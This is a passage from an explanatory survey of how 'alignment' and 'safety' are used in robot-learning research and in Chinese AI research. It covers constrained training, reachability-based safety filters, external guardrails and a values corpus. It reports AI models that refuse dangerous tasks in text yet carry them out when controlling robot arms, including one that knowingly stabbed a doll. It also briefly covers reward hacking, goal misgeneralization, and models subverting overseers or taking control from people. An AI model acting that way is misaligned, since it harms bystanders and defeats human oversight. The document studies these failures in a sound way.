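| CALVIN (simulation), instructions completed in a row | 2.16 | 1.89 | 2.57 |
| Real robot arm, success rate | 32.3% | 55.2% | 66.7% |

Kim and colleagues report relative improvements of 17.5%, 18.9% and 106.6% over models that had only the first stage of training, but these figures match a comparison with the original model. Compared with the model after the first stage, the increases are about 10%, 36% and 21%. The second stage therefore still helped in all three tests, with very little extra data. On the real arm, it improved results on two of the four tasks and made no difference to the other two. In one of those two, moving a box to a plate, the original model had done better, with 71% against 58%.

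Training on targets other than movements also raised the LIBERO score. After the same first stage, the score rose to 83.6% when the model was trained to name the next action in words, and to 85.1% when it was trained to draw the gripper's path on the image. Each target therefore gave more than half of the gain that training on movements did. On the long tasks, however, training on movements raised the score from 65.6% to 70.0%, while the other two targets lowered it.

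RoboAlign aligns a language model's reasoning and internal representations with recorded robot movements, and measures success by how often the finished robot completes its tasks. This form of task reliability is a shift from the value alignment that Russell described, because the standard is a set of recordings rather than anyone's values. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their robot follows human values, so it would be misleading to say that they redefined the older term.

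Kim and colleagues acknowledge the practical consequences of this omission in their impact statement, writing that "if the model is aligned with unsafe action trajectories", robot models built on it "may be biased toward generating unsafe actions". If the recorded robot swings its arm too close to people, a model that reproduces the swing exactly gets the full reward. They add that it is hard to find out what a model learned from once it is in use, so developers have to address the problem during training.

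### A limit on average cost

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, says that aligning vision-language-action models "with human values and safety" has become more critical than ever. It calls its own approach "safety alignment". The robot in the study moves through simulated homes, where it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

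They translate safety into five kinds of violation:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile things near the object it is handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation adds 1 to the cost of a run. The robot's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. Training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

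maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here R(π) is the average task reward per run, C(π) is the average cost per run, and b is the limit. (The full definition gives later steps slightly less weight.) Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. Training on pairwise preferences has no such constraint.

Standard training methods can only maximize a single quantity, so Zhang and colleagues combine reward and cost using a penalty weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

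R(π) − λ · (C(π) − b)

If λ is too low, the robot accepts violations to finish its task, and if it is too high, the robot may avoid the task altogether. Instead of choosing a fixed value, the researchers adjust it as training proceeds:

new λ = old λ + 0.035 × (C(π) − b)

For the object-finding task, they set the limit b at 2.32, which is 20% of the average cost of 11.60 for a robot trained only to complete its tasks. The weight starts at 0.001, so violations are barely penalized at first. If the first set of runs also has an average cost of 11.60, the excess is 9.28, and the new weight is 0.001 + 0.035 × 9.28, or about 0.326. One violation then cancels out about a third of a unit of task reward. If the average cost later drops below 2.32, the excess is negative and the weight starts to fall, so training can again put more emphasis on the task.

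The table compares this method with training for the task alone and with subtracting the safety costs directly from the reward. Each entry gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Task | Task reward only | Costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
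| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than that of the robot trained for the task alone, and its success rates were slightly higher. In scenes where completing the task was nearly impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained for the task alone, which kept colliding with things.

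Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robot had learned more than the five rules. They had GPT-4 propose five new ones, such as not knocking anything over and not bumping into walls. SafeVLA's robot rarely broke those either, but the original rules already covered more than 95% of the incidents that the new ones picked up, so the test mostly measured the same violations again. The researchers also ran the trained policy on a physical robot and say it avoided obstacles effectively, but they give no success rate.

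A limit on the average number of violations does not limit the number in any particular run. If nine runs have no violations and the tenth has 23, the average is 2.3, which is within the limit. The limit comes from another robot's performance, not from a judgement about how much damage is acceptable. None of Zhang and colleagues' five rules mentions people, and every violation counts the same, whether the robot bumps a door or touches a hot stove. They agree that real use would require weighting violations by severity.

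### States from which the robot can stay safe

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) objects that SafeVLA applies its penalty throughout training, even where the robot is in no danger. This can make the robot needlessly cautious in some places while it still breaks the rules in others. The paper proposes separating the states from which the robot can still stay safe from those in which it has to recover.

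The distinction comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A safety margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest wall, is negative when the robot violates a rule. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If this value is negative, a violation is unavoidable. The version used in training also discounts the future.

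Suppose a robot cart is 2 metres from a wall and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. At 1 metre per second, it needs half a metre to stop, so it can stop 1.5 metres from the wall. At 2.5 metres per second, it needs 3.1 metres, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. Whether the cart can stay safe therefore depends on its speed as well as its distance from the wall.

ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate this value from camera images. The robot trains only for task reward when the estimate is above a threshold, and only to get back to safety when it is below. The strength of this recovery training rises and falls with the average cost, much like SafeVLA's λ, but it applies only in states below the threshold. The second network is not needed after training, so the finished robot has no safety filter. Both methods therefore differ from *VLSA*, which adds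 an external guardrail to a robot model. *SafeDojo* (2026) classes SafeVLA's approach as "policy-level alignment", separate from interventions made while the robot is running.

The training also needs a safety margin for every image. In most of the tests, Tayal and Nambi get it by asking a vision-language model narrow questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They weight the answers by hand and calibrate the total against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The boundary between safe and unsafe therefore depends on an AI model's ratings and the researchers' weights.

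Tayal and Nambi report that, in simulations, ShieldVLA reduces safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. Success here means that the robot reached its goal without any violations.

| Test | Cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Reduction | Success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 2.66 → 1.30 | 51% | 22% → 32% |
| Wheeled robot finding a ball | 14.6 → 6.90 | 53% | 34% → 54% |
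| Household robot, navigation | 1.82 → 1.44 | 21% | 59% → 68% |
| Household robot, fetching | 8.98 → 5.50 | 39% | 34% → 49% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 → 3.50 | 74% | 34% → 45% |

The five reductions average 47%, not the reported 57%. Comparing total costs instead gives 55%. The reported figure is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost in the first test was zero, as Tayal and Nambi say in one passage, but their results list it as 1.30. The improvement is substantial by any of these calculations, and the success rate rose in every test. But the robot completed at most 68% of its runs without a violation, and the researchers describe their safety claims as empirical rather than formal.

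Separating the states seems mainly to help the robot finish its tasks. In another experiment on the ball-finding test, Tayal and Nambi kept their second network but used it to calculate a penalty that applied in every state, as in SafeVLA. The cost was 7.8 and the success rate 33%, compared with 6.9 and 54% with the separation. Most of the reduction in cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 therefore came from the new way of estimating danger.

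Safety and usefulness still conflict. Replacing the detailed ratings in the same test with a simple record of collisions reduced the cost to 2.8, but also reduced the success rate to 31%. Similarly, a method based on control barrier functions had a cost of 1.22 on household navigation, slightly lower than ShieldVLA's, but succeeded in only 24% of runs.

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both align a robot's trained policy with limits on physical harm that its developers have written down. Alignment succeeds when the robot violates fewer of these limits and completes more tasks. Despite the reference to human values, the methods fit task reliability better than social judiciousness, because the developers choose the limits and measure the robot's behaviour against them. Avoiding damage is one thing people value, so this use narrows value alignment rather than replacing it with an unrelated standard.

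This kind of work is also older than its current name. Eitan Altman published a book on constrained decision problems of this kind in 1999, and researchers had long called the training methods "safe reinforcement learning". Zhang and colleagues took part of their training procedure from Safe-RLHF, a method for language models, and "safety alignment" was already a familiar phrase in that field. Neither they nor Tayal and Nambi test whether the robot lets people stop or correct it, which Soares and Fallenstein included in alignment in 2014.

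## Control and robotics researchers who separate alignment from safety

SafeVLA uses "safety alignment" to mean a limit on physical harm, but other researchers in control and robotics distinguish alignment from safety. They use "alignment" to mean training a model on people's preferences and "safety" to mean limits that hold whatever the model has learned. They argue that alignment, as language-model developers practise it, does too little for machines that can injure someone, though they don't claim that enforcing limits with a filter gives a machine human values.

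### Values as the objective, needs as constraints

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) drew this distinction most precisely in *Human-AI Safety*. Both work on robots, at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton respectively, and Fisac had written about value alignment in 2017. They divide what people want from an AI system into values and needs. Values form the objective, which the system should satisfy as well as it can, while needs are constraints because violating one could do "unacceptable, often irreparable damage". A system is safe if it meets people's critical needs at all times.

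Bajcsy and Fisac's main example is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, which is harmless in itself, but the child picks a metal one and puts it in the microwave. A safe reply would have specified a microwave-safe bowl. They compare this to a car that speeds towards stopped traffic until braking can no longer prevent a collision.

A filter for harmful sentences would not flag "take a bowl", and preference training might not discourage it either. Suppose one child in 200 would reach for a metal bowl. The short reply works for the other 199, and labelers may well prefer it to a longer one. Its average result is excellent, but the one child is enough to violate a constraint that must always hold.

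### A game against the worst plausible user

Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a game to find out which replies meet such a constraint. The state of the game consists of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's picture of the situation. At each turn the AI and the person both act, and all three parts can change. The AI can't directly observe the person's beliefs and intentions, so the analysis has to rely on the AI's picture of the situation.

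A safety margin ℓ is negative when the AI judges that the person's critical needs may no longer be met. The value of a position is

V = max over AI strategies of min over human behaviour of (the smallest ℓ ever reached)

This is the reachability calculation used in ShieldVLA, with an imaginary adversary added that always chooses the most dangerous actions the person could take. If V is at least 0, the AI has a strategy that, by the AI's own assessment, keeps the person safe whatever the person does.

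The adversary can pick only actions that the designers consider possible, so what counts as safe depends heavily on their assumptions. Suppose the chatbot could suggest any bowl, a glass bowl with a warning against metal, or a bowl of cold cereal. The designers will count the glass bowl as safe if they assume that children heed a clear warning, but can accept only the cereal if they allow for a child who ignores it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might exclude reckless behaviour by people who know the consequences. That works for most adults, but it is less clear whether a six-year-old understands the danger of microwaving metal.

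An AI that only played this game would be safe but of little use. As Bajcsy and Fisac point out, if avoiding failure were enough, "we could simply not turn it on". They therefore build the game into a safety filter with three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to keep the person safe
- a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback could still do so after a proposed action
- an intervention scheme, which lets the action through if the monitor approves and changes it otherwise

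The filter intervenes as late as it safely can. It could let "Take a bowl" through if the chatbot were certain to get another turn before the child started the microwave, because the chatbot could still ask what the bowl was made of. If the child might start heating the food without replying, the chatbot has to warn the child immediately.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that an AI with this filter never reaches a state it classifies as a failure, provided that the conversation starts in a state the monitor classifies as safe and the person's behaviour stays within the designers' assumptions. The theorem holds for any underlying model and any fallback policy, though a poor fallback policy makes the filter intervene more often. But it depends on accurate predictions from the monitor and covers only failures that the AI can detect, so a chatbot could hurt someone without detecting the harm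 and still satisfy the condition. The barrier-function work on language models has the same limitation.

The filter for chatbots is a proposal, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect its learned parts to provide statistical assurances rather than firm guarantees. They offer a few exchanges with GPT-4, which they call anecdotal, to suggest that a model could recognise people's needs. In one, a user whose parents were out got instructions for making popcorn. When asked whether the user might have come to harm, GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it.

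### The same movement over a mug and over a hand

In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues made a related case about robots that run on foundation models, the large, broadly trained networks behind chatbots. They work mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, and their senior author, George Pappas, is one of the editors of the 2023 control roadmap. Chatbots learned through alignment to refuse harmful requests, Pappas explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), but a robot also has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room.

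Pappas's example is pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez (2026), a co-author of the paper, adds in *AI robots can go rogue* that the tilt of the kettle, the flow of water and the path of the arm can be the same in both cases. A rule about the movement therefore can't distinguish them, and neither can a rule about the instruction, since "pour the water" is an ordinary request.

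Safety depends on context for chatbots as well as robots. Barez calls chatbot safety absolute, because a model shouldn't give anyone a recipe for a bomb. But the child with the metal bowl is talking to a chatbot, and whether the reply is harmful depends on what is in the kitchen. A robot adds physical force and leaves less time for anyone to step in.

In October 2026, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence that a model's refusals in text don't establish that it will refuse unsafe tasks when it controls a robot. The study tested seven leading models on the same five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium battery pack in a pot of water, and changed only how the models responded. The table shows the results of the text tests and of simulations with a two-armed robot.

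| What the model produces | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| A program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Gripper movements, using camera images | 19% |
| Gripper movements, using images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

When six of the models controlled a physical robot's gripper, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals, because with the same list of objects, the models refused the battery task in 68 of 70 written plans but never when they controlled the gripper. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is much too large for that to explain.

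Sun and colleagues also read the records of the physical trials to find out why the models complied. Often a model misidentified the object, and sometimes it named the object but did not work out what would happen. In the 174 runs where models complied with the burner task, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these dangers when asked in text. In a few runs, a model understood what it was doing and went ahead. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a doll and stabbed it, after refusing that task in every text test.

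Sun and colleagues classify only this last kind of case as an "alignment failure", but they call the overall drop a failure of alignment to generalize. They therefore use "alignment" for something that should carry over from chat to action, whereas Robey and colleagues use it for the training that failed to carry over. A robot that doesn't recognise a battery pack, like the assistant that buys the wrong fruit, may be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Leike and colleagues'.

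Going "beyond alignment" still includes training. According to Penn Engineering, Robey and colleagues recommend explicit written rules for the AI, checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software, and training on data about safe and unsafe actions. SafeVLA's developers would call that training alignment, and many language-model developers would also call written rules alignment. Barez goes further and wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. Such zones would also stop a robot from helping a patient out of bed, so the robot would still need some way to judge context.

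### Guardrails outside the model

Several of the same researchers had already built one such checkpoint. In 2025, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues introduced RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a robot controlled by a language model. A second language model, which does not receive the user's messages, takes general rules written in ordinary language and applies them to a map of the robot's surroundings. It produces constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or must happen in a certain order. For example, a rule against endangering people might become a constraint never to enter a particular corridor.

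Another component then compares the robot's plan with these constraints. If they conflict, it finds a plan that satisfies the constraints and departs as little as possible from what the user asked for. When people deliberately tried to misuse the robot, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%, without impairing its performance on safe ones. The logic ensures that the final plan obeys the constraints, but whether the constraints are right depends on the general rules and on the second language model's reading of the scene.

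In a follow-up, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) have the robot infer constraints as it moves. For instance, it should work out that a row of cones marks a prohibited area or that a moving forklift calls for caution. In tests that included a hospital and a warehouse, the system did almost as well as an ideal version and much better than methods that ignored context.

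*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a general claim. Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety means that the robot stays within physical limits, for example by avoiding collisions. Decision safety means that its actions make sense in context, so that it doesn't put a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and can trust it. They argue that no mechanism inside the model, or at a single stage of the robot's software, can provide all three.

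They propose separate modules that monitor the robot and intervene. A "decision gate" can reject a plan, and an "action gate" can change the motor commands. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. With coordinated gates, the robot slows down, keeps 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and puts the pan down farther away.

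Kim and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that developers should train safety into the model. They mention RLHF, training on written principles, and proposals to make safety an aim from the beginning of training. They object that this approach leaves nothing to stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors.

Supporters of training can make a better case than the paper gives them. The hard part of the hot-pan example is noticing the child, knowing that the pan is hot and predicting where the child will go. A guardrail has to do all of this to help, so it would probably be another capable model that somebody had to train. A filter is also limited by what the robot proposes. A robot that understands the danger can wait until the child has left instead of proposing bad routes that the filter has to keep correcting. SafeVLA, which has no filter, reduced violations without completing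 fewer tasks. Nobody can list every hazard in advance, so a model trained to be cautious may be the only protection against those that the guardrail's designers missed. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson therefore call, on the Effective Altruism Forum, for new alignment techniques for robots and much more safety training data.

This is a strong argument that training is necessary, but Kim and colleagues only deny that it is sufficient. The robot trials support them, since models that refused dangerous requests in text carried them out when they controlled the arms. The trials also suggest that a separate check could help even if it uses a similar model, because the models could name the danger of heating a pressurized can when asked about it, and a monitor would run that check every time.

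How much a guardrail adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a robot proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and its guardrail misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if half of the robot's errors come from blind spots that the guardrail shares, one gets through about once in 2,000 tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want guardrails that share no parameters or training objectives with the robot's model and share as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when both are foundation models.

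*LEASH* (2026), a system from November, is an example. It adds a separate decision model that reviews the task, each action and every irreversible step. Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally caused harm at high rates when they controlled robots without it, and LEASH reduced harm with all six. However, the robot's planner and all three checks use the same safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

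Guardrail researchers and AI safety researchers have begun to use the same terms. The AI safety forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* also uses "action safety" and "decision safety". According to the post, existing methods are adequate for action safety, while decision safety is a new problem that arrived with foundation models.

### Naming the layer

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) also draws on control theory but keeps the word "alignment" for all of this work. Perrier, of the University of Technology Sydney, sees two gaps in alignment research. First, most results are observations about particular models and don't generalize the way control theory does. Second, researchers lack a common way to say which part of a system a method acts on, so it is hard to tell whether two methods will work together. To close the second gap, Perrier proposes an "alignment control stack" of ten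 layers.

| Layer | Example of control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Limiting a processor's power |
| 2. System software | Isolating an AI program from other programs |
| 3. AI framework | Capping the size of training updates |
| 4. Model architecture | Choosing the network's structure |
| 5. Training process | Selecting data and the training objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Filtering answers |
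| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Altering internal parts whose function researchers have identified |
| 8. Preference and reward | RLHF and written principles |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Setting incentives for groups of AI agents |
| 10. Societal impact | Laws and audits |

In this scheme, value alignment is one topic within layer 8. An engineer who reported having "aligned" a model would have to name the layer, which would show that CBF-LLM and RLHF do different things. But the layers overlap. RLHF belongs to layer 8 but changes the model's parameters, which are in layer 5, and safety classifiers appear in both layer 6 and layer 8. The scheme also has no obvious place for a robot's emergency brake, because its physical layer covers computing hardware.

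Perrier also wants researchers to use control theory's mathematics, and illustrates this with a small model of layers 5 and 6. One controller adjusts the network's parameters during training and another corrects its output, to keep a measure such as toxicity near a target. The quantity to minimize includes (y − y*)², where y is the measure and y* the target. Perrier's example of a target is a toxicity score no higher than some threshold, but this formula penalizes scores below the threshold as well as above it. With a threshold of 0.2, it penalizes a harmless text scoring 0.1 as much as a text scoring 0.3. Applying Bajcsy and Fisac's distinction between objectives and constraints would have revealed the problem.

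The model also assumes that the output depends linearly on the parameters, which is far from true of a language model. Perrier anticipates the objection that such systems are too complex for formal control, and replies that engineers have methods for uncertain systems and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds. Perrier also responds to the objection that people can't write down their values precisely enough, saying that this problem affects every method that optimizes something, which is correct but doesn't solve the problem.

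### Who chooses the constraints

The researchers who contrast alignment with safety use a narrow meaning of "alignment". They apply it to foundation models trained to match people's preferences or to refuse harmful requests, and they define success as giving answers people like or refusing when appropriate. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda set broader requirements for alignment, including good behaviour outside tests. Much of what Robey and colleagues place beyond alignment was therefore part of alignment before language-model developers adopted the word.

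The separation also has a precedent within AI safety. Christiano's definition of alignment excluded confinement and, by the same reasoning, guardrails, which supports the engineers' decision to give them another name. Perrier cites later work on "AI control", the search for ways to stay safe even if a model tries to subvert its overseers.

Safety still depends on human values when engineers separate it from alignment. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, distinguish specifying a constraint from satisfying it. They apply ideas from robotics to conversational AI, using an "observer" model to check another model's behaviour over a whole interaction. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. Control theory can help satisfy a constraint such as "do not escalate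 conflict", but it can't determine what counts as escalation in a particular school. Ramnauth and colleagues note that people disagree about what is safe.

Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for a system's constraints. Designers can write rules on behalf of society, or the system can draw on common sense, such as the assumption that nobody wants to be electrocuted. A user can state an individual need, such as an allergy. The system can also infer an unstated need, for example by detecting that a subject upsets the user. These sources can conflict. A rule that keeps robots away from construction sites suits a delivery robot but not one searching for survivors after an earthquake. The 1 metre that protects a child from a hot pan is also someone's judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

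Calling something a need makes it a constraint, which nothing in the objective can outweigh. Bajcsy and Fisac's examples of failure include injury and financial ruin, but also psychological harm and social ostracism. If a chatbot must avoid any reply that could distress any plausible user, it can say very little about illness or death. Treating distress only as a matter of preference would let a sufficiently popular answer outweigh it. Someone has to decide whether avoiding distress is a need or a preference, because the mathematics works either way.

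Their definition also covers only one person at a time, and it may be impossible to satisfy several people's needs together. In the invented example of the car behind a cyclist, each path exposed the passenger or the cyclist to a risk of at least 8. If both needed a limit of 5, no path would be safe, and a filter could not choose a path without a rule about whose need comes first.

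## Value alignment in Chinese research and debate

Much Chinese writing on alignment is about who should set the limits that engineers enforce on machines, and which values to base them on. Some authors take these values from official doctrine, while others look for values that all people share. Several philosophers doubt that humans alone should set the standard.

### 对齐 and 价值对齐

The Chinese word for alignment is 对齐 (*duìqí*), an ordinary verb for lining things up. Chinese word processors use it for left-aligned text. Adding 价值 (*jiàzhí*, "value") gives 价值对齐, "value alignment". The psychologists Jin and Liu (2025) use the variant 价值观对齐 in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*. The extra character, 观, shows that they mean the values people hold.

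Chinese authors trace value alignment to many of the same people as English-language authors do. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) start with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, continue with Wiener's 1960 warning, and credit Russell with the term "value alignment" in 2014. In 2023 a Changsha publisher released Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in Chinese as 人机对齐, "human–machine alignment". In a January 2024 newspaper article, the philosopher Liu Yongmou called AI alignment a dangerous attempt. There may be earlier examples.

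Some authors use the word more loosely. Wang Shao, in *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, uses 对齐 for bringing ethical oversight and law into line with each other, neither of which is an AI system. In management research, Wang, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *企业人工智能价值对齐* ("Enterprise AI value alignment"), review alignment as a way for companies to reduce ethical and safety risks when they use AI in strategy, marketing and personnel decisions. They say Chinese research on this is at an early stage.

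### A survey that kept the broad meaning

A survey led by researchers at Peking University keeps nearly everything that "alignment" meant before 2022. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, define the goal as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". They cite Leike and colleagues for this, but add that alignment concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities, which brings them closer to Christiano. They divide the goal into four aims, abbreviated as RICE:

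- robustness, meaning that the system behaves as intended even in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- interpretability, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its decisions
- controllability, meaning that people can direct, correct and stop it
- ethicality, meaning that it respects society's moral norms

Robustness and controllability correspond to demands in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda that systems behave well in situations they were not tested in and let programmers correct them. Interpretability addresses a weakness of preference training, which is that labelers see only a model's outputs.

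Ji and colleagues also count more activities as alignment than most earlier definitions do. Forward alignment, in their terms, means training a system on human feedback and training it to handle situations that differ from its training data. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned and governing it accordingly, including through safety tests, the study of a model's internal workings, and oversight by governments and companies. Christiano's definition covers only what a system is trying to do, so it excludes inspections and laws.

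The survey describes two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a faulty measure without doing what people wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns the wrong goal even though the measure is right. For example, researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

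It can be hard to tell whether a model has misgeneralized or has learned to exploit its labelers' scoring. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless gives detailed instructions for something dangerous. If the labelers would have marked that answer down, the chatbot has misgeneralized. If they tended to reward detail because it seemed helpful, the chatbot has learned to exploit their scoring.

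Ji and colleagues take the risk of human extinction seriously. They describe a path to catastrophe in which people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human intentions and values, and people lose control of their future. They also cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5%. They caution that such results may depend on how the question is worded.

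Ji, Qiu and colleagues presented the Chinese version, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, at China's national conference on computational linguistics in July 2024. It has the same definition and four aims as the English version. Its abstract repeats the 2023 statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while the abstract of the February 2024 English version mentions only growing risks from misalignment. A journal version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026.

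The survey is strong evidence that "alignment" didn't simply narrow as it spread to new places. It covers systems ranging from today's language models to machines smarter than people, uses human intentions and values as the standard, and requires several kinds of evidence for success. But researchers who build a dataset have to decide which people's intentions and values to use, a choice that a survey can leave open.

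### A corpus of 257,609 rules

In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) chose China's twelve core socialist values, which the Communist Party promotes. They work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Beijing institutions, including a laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Their corpus, which they first called the Chinese Values Corpus, contains 257,609 rules of behaviour that developers can use to test and train language models.

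Four of the values concern the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four concern society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four concern individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). Many of these words would also appear on other countries' lists, so the definitions matter. The corpus defines freedom, for example, as "individual autonomy and choice within the legal framework". Wu and colleagues used earlier literature and expert consultations to divide the twelve values into 50 more specific "derived values".

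Each rule must combine a judgement with an action. "It is unfriendly to crush someone's dreams" qualifies, but "Boats are expensive" does not because it only states a fact.

Many of the rules are not originally Chinese. Wu and colleagues started with two English-language collections based mainly on Western settings, and had the Chinese language model Qwen2.5-72B remove rules that did not fit their framework. This left 71,411 rules, which make up 27% of the initial corpus. They also collected 232,572 descriptions of situations from Chinese sources, mostly web pages but also the *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Qwen turned these into rules; a report of a raid on ancient tombs, for instance, became the rule that raiding ancient tombs is immoral. Filtering left another 190,678 rules.

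### What the agreement figures measure

Forty people with backgrounds in AI or philosophy then reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with two people checking each one. They decided whether a rule fitted the framework, conflicted with it or had nothing to do with values, and rewrote faulty rules where they could. A third person settled disagreements.

Wu and colleagues report that the first two reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

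κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 94% of the reviewed rules ended up fitting the framework, so two people who assigned labels at random in the final proportions would agree about 88.5% of the time. If kappa covers these three labels, a value of 0.85 means the reviewers agreed on about 98.3% of the rules, since (0.983 − 0.885)/0.115 is about 0.85.

The agreement score shows that the reviewers applied their instructions consistently, but not that they personally held these values or that most Chinese people do. The instructions included an example rule that it is good to propose ideas about compensating surrogate mothers. Reviewers were to mark it as conflicting with Chinese values and replace it with "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles." A reviewer who disagreed could still follow this instruction and so raise the agreement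 score. Each reviewer checked 1,800 rules in about three hours, or about six seconds per rule.

Qwen reviewed the remaining 226,000 or so rules, using the human decisions as examples. People had removed 5.5% of the rules they reviewed and rewritten about 4%. The paper's totals imply that Qwen removed only about 0.4% but rewrote 17%. This difference may partly come from how the researchers chose the rules for human review, but Qwen may also have applied the criteria differently, and the kappa figure does not cover its decisions.

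Wu and colleagues also ran a separate test that measured people's views more directly. They chose six sensitive themes on which their corpus and the Western collections gave contrasting advice, and had Qwen write 170 scenarios. Each scenario offered one response based on a rule from the corpus, one based on a Western rule and one distractor. Five Chinese people who had not worked on the corpus chose among the responses without knowing where each came from. Seven language models took the same test. The table shows how often each group chose the response based on the corpus, with the models grouped by their developers' country.

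| Theme | Five Chinese people | Three Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Firearms | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| Suicide | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Surrogacy | 96% | 89% | 59% |
| Politics | 86% | 84% | 37% |
| Prejudice | 80% | 91% | 79% |

On drugs and suicide, nearly everyone chose the corpus's answer, so those themes reveal little that is specific to China. The American models differed most on politics. Wu and colleagues treat politics separately and base their main claim about the models on the other five themes. This avoids mixing a political dispute with questions such as drug use, but it sets aside the theme where the choice of an official framework probably matters most. Five people are also far too few to represent Chinese opinion.

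### Training on the rules

Wu and colleagues also used the corpus for training. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 5,000 questions based only on the names of derived values, and another 5,000 based on those names and specific rules. It then answered each question without seeing the value or the rule. The researchers trained two small models on the questions and answers and tested them on CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement.

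| Model | Before training | Trained with value names | Trained with value names and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 53.1% | 66.0% |

Specific rules clearly produced better training questions than abstract values did, and training on the questions based on abstract values made Llama worse. This may be partly because the questions based on rules were more varied, though Wu and colleagues say they haven't shown that variety caused the improvement. The corpus shaped only the questions, so the small models learned to imitate DeepSeek's moral judgement.

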